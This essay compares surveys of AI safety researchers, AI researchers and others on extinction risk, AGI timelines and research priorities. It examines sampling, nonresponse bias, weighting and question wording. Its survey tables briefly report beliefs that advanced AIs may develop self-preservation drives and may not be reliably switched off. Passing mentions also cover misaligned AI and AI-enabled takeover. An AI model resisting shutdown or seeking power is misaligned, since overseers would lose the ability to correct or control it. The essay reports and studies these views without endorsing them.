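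O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts gets its striking numbers by treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and asking them to estimate the probability of extinction. They have a point about how people use such numbers. A quarter of AI Impacts' respondents gave extinction or something similar a chance of at least 25%. Unless the two samples were very different, many people who would give such an estimate must name another concern when asked what worries them most.

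AI Impacts' results show the same pattern within one survey. In 2024, 83% of respondents thought that AI making it easy to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. For two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals, the shares were 46% and 43%. Respondents may have been thinking about which problems are most certain to arise, and misinformation is already a problem. They may also have given probabilities just because they were asked for them, without holding them firmly.

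Safety researchers can give the same number as other AI researchers and react to it very differently. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. He considers that risk absurdly high and says he would quit if he didn't believe that his work directly reduces it. The median AI researcher also gave 10%, though for a broader set of outcomes, but most AI researchers don't work on reducing the risk.

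Safety researchers and other AI researchers largely agree that the problem is real. AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked AI researchers about the danger that advanced AI gives people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents generally didn't think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. The share who want society to prioritize safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024.

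Safety researchers and other AI researchers disagree much more about slowing down. AI Impacts asked AI researchers what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Only 9% chose "much slower". Among the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed that year, over 60% favoured pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll, nearly 40% of AI researchers wanted to slow the most advanced systems, but the poll had only 103 respondents, so support could easily be unchanged since 2024.

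### The same statements, put to both groups

All these comparisons are between questions from different surveys. Field avoided this problem by asking safety researchers, academics and industry staff to rate the same nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). To write the statements, he used a language model to find objections to AI safety in 42 interviews with AI experts, then reworded the nine most common ones.

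| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may be moral patients, whose welfare matters | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods of machine learning can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
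| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The means in the safety column almost certainly come from seven people, since all nine are multiples of one-seventh. By the same test, the industry group had 14 people and the academic group probably had 55.

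The seven people's ratings on turning AIs off averaged 1.29, so they add up to nine. The lowest possible total is seven, so at least five people must have strongly disagreed, and nobody can have agreed. Academics' ratings were spread across the scale, with a mean near the middle. Even with only seven people, a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance, because they were so close to unanimous.

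The safety researchers in the survey may not represent the field. Most of them came from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was also a fellow when he ran the survey. People on the same programme read and discuss much of the same material, so their seven answers are weaker evidence than seven independent ones. A more varied group would surely still disagree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but perhaps less uniformly.

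All three groups agreed that advanced AIs are slightly more likely than not to develop a drive for self-preservation. The industry staff rejected the idea that safety work wastes time even more firmly than the safety researchers did. Overall, 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that those risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible because a risk can be overstated and still deserve concern.

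Disagreement over whether existing methods can produce AGI may explain several of the other gaps. Someone who thinks AGI still needs a breakthrough has less reason to worry about it now. Field published his results in February 2025, and AI has advanced so quickly since then that academics and industry staff might well respond to this statement differently today.

### Does unfamiliarity explain the difference?

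Field thinks some scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research. He asked respondents how well they knew four terms from the safety literature, including instrumental convergence (the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on) and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI that is more capable than they are). Of those who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

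The link he found between familiarity and concern is modest, though he calls it strong in his conclusion. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief (the square of the correlation).

The seven safety researchers could have produced much of this correlation by themselves. They know the terms because of their jobs, and they rated the statement about overstated risks about 1.4 standard deviations lower than everyone else. They were about 8% of the sample. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, which is a guess, the difference between them and the others would produce a correlation of about −0.15, even if familiarity made no difference at all among academics and industry staff:

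0.08 × 0.92 × 1.5 × (−1.4) ≈ −0.15

Concern about AI could also lead people to learn the terms, because people who are already worried have a reason to read about it. Many safety researchers entered the field this way. A correlation isn't enough to tell this apart from Field's explanation, because both predict that people who know the terms will be more concerned.

Field's survey included an experiment that could have shown whether ignorance of the arguments was the main reason for low concern. If it was, reading warnings should have raised concern. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, then had them rate the nine statements again. Three passages warned about the dangers of advanced technology, two of them specifically about AI, and the fourth was a news story about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. The warnings raised concern slightly at most,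 and Field couldn't rule out that the increase was due to chance.

This counts only slightly against the unfamiliarity explanation. Respondents spent less than five minutes reading, and only 87 got past this part of the survey. That leaves about 22 people per passage, enough to detect only a large change of opinion. Reading several papers, or arguing with a colleague for a month, might still change people's minds.

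Researchers can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Yet 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives, the best-known example of instrumental convergence. At least 14% must therefore have agreed with the example without really knowing the term.

A sceptic could also attribute safety researchers' views to unfamiliarity, since those in Field's survey knew somewhat less about standard machine-learning topics than the other respondents did. Many AI researchers hold a similar view of worried people in general. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI are due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. Each side has some evidence that the other knows less about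 its subject, but neither has shown that this is why they disagree.

### Effective altruists

Comparing safety researchers with effective altruists is harder, because many people are both. The safety field's newest risk estimate came from a summit run by the Centre for Effective Altruism.

In 2024 AE Studio surveyed about 250 effective altruists as well as alignment researchers. Berg and colleagues described the effective altruists as lukewarm about AI risk, but Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that regularly surveys the movement, disputed that description.

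An average rating in the middle of a scale can't settle the dispute, because very different sets of opinions can produce the same average. Suppose 100 people rate AI risk as a cause from 1 to 5. If 50 give it 3 and 50 give it 4, the mean is 3.5 and the whole group is lukewarm. The mean is also 3.5 if 50 give it 5 and 50 give it 2, but then half the group thinks AI is the most important thing to work on. Effective altruists could easily be divided like this, since the movement also includes people devoted to reducing global poverty or improving animal welfare, who compete for some of the same money.

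A low rating for AI as a cause doesn't imply a low p(doom) either. Someone might think a catastrophe quite likely and still give to malaria charities, because they can see what those charities achieve and doubt that another donation would make AI any safer. So even if Berg and colleagues are right that the effective altruists were lukewarm, the effective altruists may still consider catastrophe at least as likely as safety researchers do.

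### The estimates side by side

Field, AE Studio and the UCL team didn't ask for a probability of catastrophe, so they aren't in the table. The most similar questions in the table are from the 2020 survey of safety researchers and AI Impacts' two extinction surveys.

| Group | Fielded | Respondents | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers (Clarke and colleagues) | August 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
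| Summit attendees | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI, at any time | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts, in Portfolio) | December 2024 | part of 1,489, who each got one of three versions | The same | 10% | 18.3% |
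| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | 2,704 | An extremely bad long-run outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 5% | 9% |
| Existential-risk specialists (forecasting tournament) | 2022 | 15 | Extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | 4.75% | not given |
| AI experts (forecasting tournament) | 2022 | part of a group of 59 | The same | 3% | not given |
| Superforecasters (forecasting tournament) | 2022 | 88 | The same | 0.38% | not given |

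## Who is asked, and who answers?

No survey has reached all AI safety researchers, because nobody has a complete list of them. Each team has relied on a sampling frame, a list or channel that reaches some of the people it wants to study, and many of the people contacted didn't reply.

### Why nobody has a complete list

There is no official register of AI safety researchers to survey, as there usually is for doctors, because nobody needs a licence or a particular degree to work in the field. Publication records are incomplete too, because some of the work appears only in blog posts or is never shared outside a company. Staff lists at safety organisations are fairly easy to compile, but they would probably miss most of the people who publish safety papers at the leading machine-learning conferences.

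Even a perfect list would contain an unusual group of people, because many enter the field after concluding that the risk is high. Suppose half of all AI researchers put the risk at 5% and half at 30%, and the worried half are ten times as likely to move into safety. Of every 11 people who move, ten give 30% and one gives 5%, so their mean is:

(10 × 30% + 1 × 5%) ÷ 11 ≈ 28%

The mean for all AI researchers in this example is 17.5%. A survey of every safety researcher would correctly find an average of 28%, but the difference of about 10 points comes from who joins the field, not from anything they learn on the job. Selection also continues after people join, since someone who comes to think the danger is small has less reason to stay.

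Timeline estimates probably have the same problem to a lesser extent, because people who expect AGI in the distant future have less reason to work on its dangers now.

### Whom each channel misses

| Channel | Surveys that used it | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at organisations the surveyors chose | Clarke and colleagues; part of Bensinger's survey | People at other employers, most independents, newcomers |
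| A contact who forwards the questions to colleagues | Most of Bensinger's survey | People the contact doesn't think of |
| Open posts on a forum | AE Studio, CaML | People who don't read the forum or are too busy to respond |
| Invited events | Summit on Existential Security | People the organisers don't know or don't consider leaders |
| Authors at conferences | AI Impacts, Field | Policy staff, strategists, researchers who publish elsewhere or not at all |

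The choice of organisations can matter even when two teams aim to survey nearly the same people. The 2020 and 2021 surveys had only four organisations in common, including MIRI and FHI. Bensinger also approached OpenAI and DeepMind. Clarke and colleagues instead added eight other groups, including Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal. They also included some independent researchers whom the groups recommended.

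Clarke and colleagues wanted respondents who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI, while Bensinger wanted anyone who researched long-term AI topics. In a discussion of the two surveys, Bensinger guessed that he had reached more alignment researchers who had thought little about forecasting the risk, and that Clarke and colleagues had reached more people who had carefully estimated the risk but mainly worked on something else, such as biosecurity.

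Forwarding makes it unclear who received a survey. FHI's contact sent Bensinger's questions to a fairly large group and thought five to eight of its members might not belong in it. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, approached roughly equal numbers of specialists in each subject, but some subjects drew consistently fewer answers. One possible reason is that recipients forwarded the survey to people outside the original selection. Only 53 experts replied, despite extensive outreach.

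Surveyors who recruit through their own contacts tend to find people who sympathise with the project. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), on whether AI safety and ethics should make more use of research on humans, recruited through the researchers' professional networks and among attendees of a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The paper acknowledges that it reached too few people in industry and that its interview volunteers probably favoured such research already. It argues that the real differences between groups are larger than the measured ones because sceptics are missing, but this follows only if the missing sceptics come mainly from the groups that were already the most sceptical.

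Conference authors are the only group in the table that anyone can list almost completely. For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from published papers and found email addresses for 92% of them. Few of these people work on safety, though, and most don't answer. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a response rate of 21% in 2016, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports 20% for a 2019 survey. Grace and colleagues got 15% in 2023. The sample for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a study of opinions on AI consciousness, included only 6.2% of the researchers who received an invitation in May 2024.

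### How far the missing answers could move a result

Nonresponse bias is the error that occurs when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. The 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues is a good example because it had a fixed list of 135 people, 75 of whom replied. Of those 75, 69% (about 52 people) had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since entering the field.

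Nobody knows how the other 60 would have answered, but there are only so many possibilities:

- If none of them had lowered their estimate, the true share is 52 ÷ 135, or just over 38%.
- If all of them had, the true share is 112 ÷ 135, or 83%.

The range is about 44 points wide, the same as the percentage of people who didn't reply. It would be just as wide for any other yes-or-no question that all 75 respondents answered. By comparison, the usual margin of error for 75 replies, which ignores nonresponse, is about 10 points either way.

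Both extremes are very unlikely. The conclusion that most researchers had lowered their estimate would be wrong only if at most 15 of the 60 who didn't reply (25%) had done so, compared with 69% of those who replied. A difference that large is possible but would need some explanation, so the conclusion is probably right.

Medians are less secure. Clarke and colleagues received answers from 75 of 135 people, and the median for the whole group would be the 68th-lowest answer. If the 60 missing people would all have given very low estimates of the risk, that median would be the eighth-lowest of the 75 answers received. If they would all have given very high estimates, it would be the eighth-highest. When fewer than half of the people reply, as in Bensinger's survey and all the conference surveys, this method sets no limit, because the missing answers could put the median anywhere.

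### What surveyors have learned about people who didn't reply

Comparing early replies with late ones can narrow the range. People who answer only after the third reminder almost didn't answer, so their views may resemble those of nonrespondents. If late respondents gave much lower risk estimates than early ones, the published average would probably be too high.

In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger reports a check that sounds similar but measures something else. He compared response rates according to when people *received* the questions:

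| Received | Response rate |
|---|---|
| 3–4 May | about 30% |
| 10 May | about 29% |
| 15–17 May | about 28% |

The survey closed on 26 May, so some people had more than three weeks to answer and others had only nine days. Their response rates were nearly the same, so lack of time probably wasn't why most people didn't reply. But this comparison doesn't show whether quick and slow respondents had different views, let alone what nonrespondents thought.

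The rates also can't cover everyone who received the survey. Bensinger ignored respondents who didn't name an employer, and the 27 who did were only 23% of the 117 recipients, which is lower than any of the three rates. He must also have excluded some recipients, perhaps those at DeepMind, which no respondent named as their employer.

Bensinger also noticed that people with high risk estimates tended to leave more comments on the substance of the questions, though he didn't know why. If the most worried people were also more likely to reply, the survey's averages are too high. The survey's short length may have reduced this bias a little, because Bensinger thought a short survey might attract people who were busier or less interested in the topic than those who finish a long one.

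Another approach is to pick some nonrespondents at random and press them for an answer. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried this for a 2012–13 survey of AI experts, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a repost of their original paper. They wrote personally to 28 people who hadn't replied, and three answered. All three expected human-level AI earlier than the mean for their group, so there was no sign that only sceptics had failed to reply. But three is a very small sample, and the 25 who still didn't answer may have been the most sceptical. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI research, had told them he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

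Surveyors can also look up public facts about people who didn't answer. In 2023, Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as people in general, women 66% as likely, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69% as likely. In the abstract of the journal version, they summarise this check as showing that most groups responded at similar rates, which seems generous given the figure for industry. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), a survey of AI researchers about immigration, checked 446 nonrespondents and also found that those who answered were less cited and more likely to be academics.

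Uneven response rates distort a result only if the groups also have different opinions. The error in an average is:

(share who didn't reply) × (average of those who replied − average of those who didn't)

In the 2023 survey, the median extinction estimate was 5% in both academia and industry, so the shortage of industry researchers probably had little effect on the overall median. Interest in the subject could matter more. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. But only about one in ten had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so people with a strong interest in the subject didn't dominate the sample.

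Grace and colleagues also tried to make people's decision to respond depend less on their opinions, by describing the topic vaguely and offering everyone $50. Disguising the topic is much harder in a survey of safety researchers. Bensinger's form was titled "Existential risk from AI". A 38% response from people who know exactly what the survey is about may be more biased than a 15% response from people who don't.

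### The dispute over the 2026 summit

The argument over the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security was mostly about its guest list. One critic wrote that the organisers had chosen guests largely because they agreed with a particular set of views. He associated those views with effective altruism and with two offices where many effective altruists work, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He guessed that this cluster accounts for about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

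He also objected to what happened before the poll. The reading list included memos by prominent people arguing for more work on AI-enabled takeovers by humans, and the poll then found strong support for more of that work. In his view, the organisers had invited people who mostly agreed, shown them essays by central figures in the group, and presented the poll result as what leaders of the field think.

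One of the organisers agreed that it was fair to call the guests selected, since the event was about existential risk, and confirmed that some people had read the memos and agenda before answering. But the organisers had highlighted particular memos only at the start, and soon ranked them by attendees' votes instead. Some of the highlighted memos turned out to be less popular. The organiser also thought many people had probably answered before engaging with the memos, but didn't have full data on this.

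Another reader replied that the organiser had missed the point, because several other groups also care about existential risk:

- people close to MIRI
- Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most capable systems
- academic machine-learning researchers
- people who study how many AI systems, or AI and political institutions, interact
- people around Anthropic, who are more favourable towards racing to build advanced AI

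An attendee thought two or three of the five groups had decent representation. The reader proposed a stricter test based on whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest critics of the consensus, such as Yudkowsky or Pause AI's Holly Elmore. He guessed that the summit would get a middling score. He worried more that an event this size mixes a few influential thinkers with many other people, so its averages don't really describe "leaders".

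The criticism of the guest list matters more for the risk estimates, though it is hard to tell whether the list raised or lowered them. The missing MIRI and Pause AI supporters would presumably have raised the average, and the missing academics would have lowered it. Suppose the critic is right that the summit's cluster makes up 30% of the field, and the summit's mean of 34% describes that cluster. The mean for the whole field would then be about 21% if everyone else averaged 15%, and about 52% if they averaged 60%.

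The memos are more of a problem for the questions about where resources should go, because they argued for particular answers to them. If the organisers recorded when each person answered, they could test whether the memos influenced answers by comparing those given before and after the memos became available.

### How much an audience can select itself

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin of Harvard and Nate Soares of MIRI, gives some idea of how strong self-selection can be. It reports on a public lecture that Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed a survey both before and after the event.

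Before the talk, the median answer for the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% band, and the mean was 50.5%. Among the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

Self-selection doesn't account for the whole gap. Kestin and Soares list several other differences:

- The audience came from a different population. It included many people who worked outside academia and some who had retired.
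- Their version of the question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the estimates.
- People chose from seven bands, whereas the AI researchers could enter any number.
- AI had advanced a great deal in the more than two years between the surveys.

Kestin and Soares also asked their audience whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the same wording as other surveys. Before the talk, 93% agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The wording can't explain these gaps, though the passage of time and the small number of undergraduates in the audience (four) might partly explain them. Before the talk, people who already knew a lot about the topic gave much the same risk estimates as people who knew little, so the high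 estimates probably had more to do with who chooses to attend a lecture with that title than with expertise.

An hour of talk and discussion raised the audience's mean estimate by about 6 points, but most of the increase came from people who knew less about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Most of the summit's guests had thought about AI risk for years, so its memos may have changed few minds about how large the risk is. Preferences about funding could be easier to influence.

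### Why weighting can't fix this

Pollsters often correct an unbalanced sample by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others. If women are half of a population but only 20% of a sample, each woman's answer counts 2.5 times (50 ÷ 20) and each man's counts 0.625 times (50 ÷ 80). Weighting requires knowing the population's true proportions, which for a national poll usually come from a census.

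Not everyone who received Bensinger's survey answered it, and MIRI staff were slightly overrepresented among those who named an employer. They were 17 of the 117 recipients (about 15%) but 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer (about 19%). Their mean answer to the misalignment question was 80%, compared with 28% for the others, so weighting MIRI back to 15% would lower the mean for the 27 from about 37.5% to 35.5%.

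That would make the answers more representative of the people Bensinger contacted, but not of the whole field. MIRI's 17 people would be only about 4% of the roughly 400 at safety organisations in 2022, and giving their answers that weight would lower the mean to about 30%. But 22 people at four organisations would then represent the other 96% of the field, including everyone at universities and smaller non-profits.

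The MIT survey of 272 experts has a similar problem. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Only 4% of those who gave their type of employer worked at a frontier AI company. Raising that share to 20% would mean counting each of those nine people's answers five times, and nobody knows whether 20% is the right target.

Weighting also assumes that the people who answered are typical of their group. If the five MIRI respondents were more worried than their colleagues, changing MIRI's weight wouldn't correct that. And there are no identifiable answers from DeepMind to weight.

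## How much do the answers depend on the wording?

The answers depend a great deal on the wording, especially for questions about dates. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave AI researchers one of two questions that mean nearly the same thing, and the two groups' combined forecasts differed by 69 years. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on safety researchers, but their comments on the surveys they took show that they often interpreted the same question differently.

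### Three definitions of catastrophe

The 2020 survey covered any existential catastrophe that better handling of AI could have prevented. This included futures in which people survive but use AI so badly that they fall permanently and drastically short of their potential. Bensinger's misalignment question covered only drastic losses that happen because AI systems don't do what their deployers intend. The summit question covered extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100.

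| Imagined future | Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Bensinger's misalignment question, 2021 | Summit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People live well, but permanently under AIs that share their values, as the developers intended | Only if losing control is itself a drastic loss | No | Yes if read literally, but some respondents said no |
| A dictator uses obedient AI to make his rule permanent | Yes | No, because the AI does what its deployer wants | Unclear, because one human keeps power |
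| Nobody builds AGI, and a nuclear war that it would have prevented kills everyone in 2050 | Yes | Not on a narrow reading | Yes |
| People stay in charge until 2150, when a misaligned AI kills everyone | Yes | Yes | No, because it happens after 2100 |

Summit respondents disagreed about the first of these futures. One took disempowerment to mean that humanity loses control and few or none of its values survive, and didn't count a future in which people deliberately hand power to a successor species that keeps many of their values. The respondent who put extinction alone below 10% seems to have defined it more broadly, since they thought disempowerment might not be bad. If both gave extinction an 8% chance and a pleasant life under AI rule a 30% chance, and expected nothing else to go wrong, the first would answer 8% and the second 38%.

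A reader of the 2020 survey raised the nuclear war example. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have said so in the instructions. Their best guess was that most respondents hadn't thought of these cases, though another reader's comment made them less sure.

Another reader objected more strongly to combining harm from too much AI with harm from too little. A 10% risk could then be a reason to shut down AI research or a reason to fund more of it. Clarke and colleagues answered that they wanted to know what might go wrong, not what to do about it. That is a fair defence of the survey, but its 10% median can't support an argument for slowing AI down.

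### How Bensinger's respondents read his questions

Bensinger let people explain their answers, and in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* four of them say what they would have answered on another reading:

| Question | Answer given | On another reading | What the other reading changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 50% | about 15% | Leaves out futures that go badly because nobody builds advanced enough AI |
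| Misalignment | 56% | 38% | Leaves out harm from AI that obeys people with bad intentions |
| Misalignment | 96% | about 85% | Leaves out deployers who don't care what their AI does |
| Too little research | 15% | about 30% | Lets the well-resourced researchers build the AGI themselves instead of handing over a blueprint |

The person who answered 50% reasoned that the best possible futures may require advanced AI that does what people want. A world that never builds such AI would then miss most of its potential value. Its simpler AI systems would also fail to do what people want, but only because they weren't capable enough, and few people would call that misalignment. Without those cases, the person's estimate fell to 15%.

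Correcting just the three answers to the misalignment question would lower the mean of the 43 numerical answers by only about 1.5 points, from roughly 40%, because those three answers would fall by 64 points in total. The effect would be much larger if many people who left no comment had also read the question broadly.

Others didn't know which reading to choose. One respondent couldn't tell whether "drastically less than it could have been" included a future that was far better than the present but could have been better still. They tried to compromise between the two readings and answered 20%.

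Wording doesn't explain every gap between surveys, though. A commenter on Bensinger's results compared them with a 2008 conference survey that asked only about extinction by 2100 due to superintelligent AI. The 2008 answers were lower, but the commenter thought the narrower question was unlikely to account for the difference, because attendees would have had to believe that it covered less than a quarter of the existential risk from AI.

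### Every task or every job

Surveys that disagree usually differ in both their respondents and their questions, which makes it hard to tell why the answers differ. AI Impacts avoided this problem within its 2023 survey by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in traits such as optimism and experience, so a difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from what they read.

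One group forecast when machines would outdo people at every *task*, and another forecast when machines would outdo people in every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should, if anything, be earlier.

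Chance is a very unlikely explanation, because 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations, and AI Impacts had found a gap of more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022 as well. It is less clear which part of the wording is responsible, since Grace and colleagues point out other differences between the two sets of questions:

- Only the people who answered about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption.
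- The people who answered about occupations first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job that they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about stubborn cases may have pushed their dates back.
- Some people may have thought of physical work only when the question was about jobs, or may have answered when employers would adopt the machines, despite an instruction to ignore adoption.

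Another experiment in the same survey changed only the format of the question. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. For machines that can do every task, people who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Someone with settled beliefs should give matching answers in both formats. The published date of 2047 weights the two formats equally, because nobody knows which is more accurate.

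The summit's organisers asked only for the year by which there is a 50% chance of AGI, and this format produces earlier dates. The median answer was 2033, seven years away. If the other format doubled that wait, as it did among AI researchers, the median would be about 2040. Summit attendees may have firmer opinions about timelines and so be less affected by the wording, but nobody has checked.

Reporting a range instead of the median year is one way to avoid false precision. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends saying that AI experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

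### Differently worded extinction questions

AI Impacts also randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about extinction. The table also includes the worst of the five long-run outcomes that nearly everyone rated separately.

| What AI researchers estimated in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
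| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An extremely bad outcome such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

A 100-year limit should lower the estimate, and the mean was slightly lower, though the difference could be due to chance. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the estimate for extinction from that cause should also be lower, but it was 3.2 points higher. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, and the 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction. People often find a specific story more believable than the broader category it belongs to. Some may also have read the question as asking how dangerous it would be *if* people couldn't control AI.

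The 9% is harder to reconcile with the other figures because it comes from largely the same people. On average, they gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment a chance of about 17% when the question asked about nothing else, but gave "extremely bad" about half that when it was one of five options. Some may not consider disempowerment extremely bad. Having to give percentages to four other outcomes probably also reminded people how many ways the future could go.

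Grace and colleagues cite another study that found a much larger effect. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when they first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues doubt that AI researchers' answers would vary nearly as much, since those who had thought more about the risk tended to give higher numbers. The same probably applies to safety researchers.

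### Physical work, budgets and midpoints

Field notes that several earlier surveys found answers to be sensitive to the definition of AGI. One reason is physical work. The summit's threshold was automating 90% of jobs, which requires robots only if more than 10% of jobs involve physical work. One respondent thought they did, but someone who put the share at 5% could ignore robots. So two people who both expect AI to master office work by 2031 and robots to be capable by 2034 could give dates three years apart.

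A reader of the summit results suggested that people agreed much more closely because they were asked about 90% of jobs instead of all of them. The middle half of the summit dates spanned only five years, while the middle half of the AI researchers' dates in 2023 ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Another reader attributed most of the difference to who answered. Nobody assigned the two definitions at random, so the results can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of who answered.

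The summit's question about resources was ambiguous in another way. It asked whether, "on the current margin", the community should direct more or less towards each risk. One critic guessed that some people had imagined a larger total budget, while others had imagined dividing up the present one. Suppose work on misaligned AI gets 70 of every 100 dollars today, and two people both think it should get 90 out of 150. One compares 90 with 70 and answers "more", while the other compares 60% with 70% and answers "less". Their answers average to zero, which looks like indifference or disagreement, even though they want the same thing. Another respondent assumed that every area deserved much more and rated mainly how neglected each one was.

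The organisers could look for this in the individual answers. Anyone who chose "more" for every area can't have been dividing a fixed budget.

In CaML's polls, a vote of 0 could come from someone who found the evidence balanced or from someone who had no idea. CaML acknowledges that it didn't separate the two, and that other unsure people may have skipped the question. A "don't know" button would have helped. The ends of the scale are ambiguous too, because CaML told voters to treat agreement as their confidence that a statement is true. A voter who is certain that animal suffering is slightly neglected should then choose +5, but many people would choose +1.

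Voters can interpret the same statement differently. Those who agreed that AI safety neglects non-human suffering tended to compare the attention it gets with what is morally at stake, while those who disagreed compared it with the attention most people would give it. One reader told CaML that his answers could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on definitions, because AGI might already exist or might never exist. He wanted questions precise enough for a forecasting site. CaML replied that more detail might make the polls less accessible. It had already added some clarifications after its expert panel answered, which could explain part of the gap between the panel and the public.

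### Should anyone ask for p(doom)?

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI thinks people should stop exchanging p(doom) figures altogether. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, reproduces his five objections:

- The chance of doom depends on what people do, so an estimate should specify a course of action.
- People with the same number may have completely different ideas of how AI will develop.
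- The numbers are rough, and forcing an intuition into one may distort it.
- Most people have never practised calibration, which means learning to give probabilities that match how often things happen.
- People use the number like a star sign, as a badge of identity, and this makes it harder to think calmly about the facts.

The first two objections are the most serious for surveys. Suppose two researchers both put p(doom) at 30%. One thinks there is a 60% chance that companies race to build superintelligence, a 50% chance of doom if they do, and no chance of doom if they don't (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). The other thinks the risk is 30% whether or not companies race. The first has an excellent reason to support a slowdown and the second has none, but a survey of p(doom) would record them as agreeing.

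People also mean different things by "doom". According to *Stop talking about p(doom)*, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses the term for the chance that AI *ever* kills everyone, while many other people include nuclear war and climate change. Neel Nanda, who has elsewhere put extinction at 10% or more, once refused to give an interviewer a number because he wasn't confident in his estimate and thought that asking for off-the-cuff figures makes them seem more important than they are.

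Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. This would reveal more about how they think, but commenters found the question at least as hard to interpret. It isn't clear whose policy the question means, or how far the risk has to fall before extinction counts as prevented. Several policies might also work only in combination, and the answers would be hard to average.

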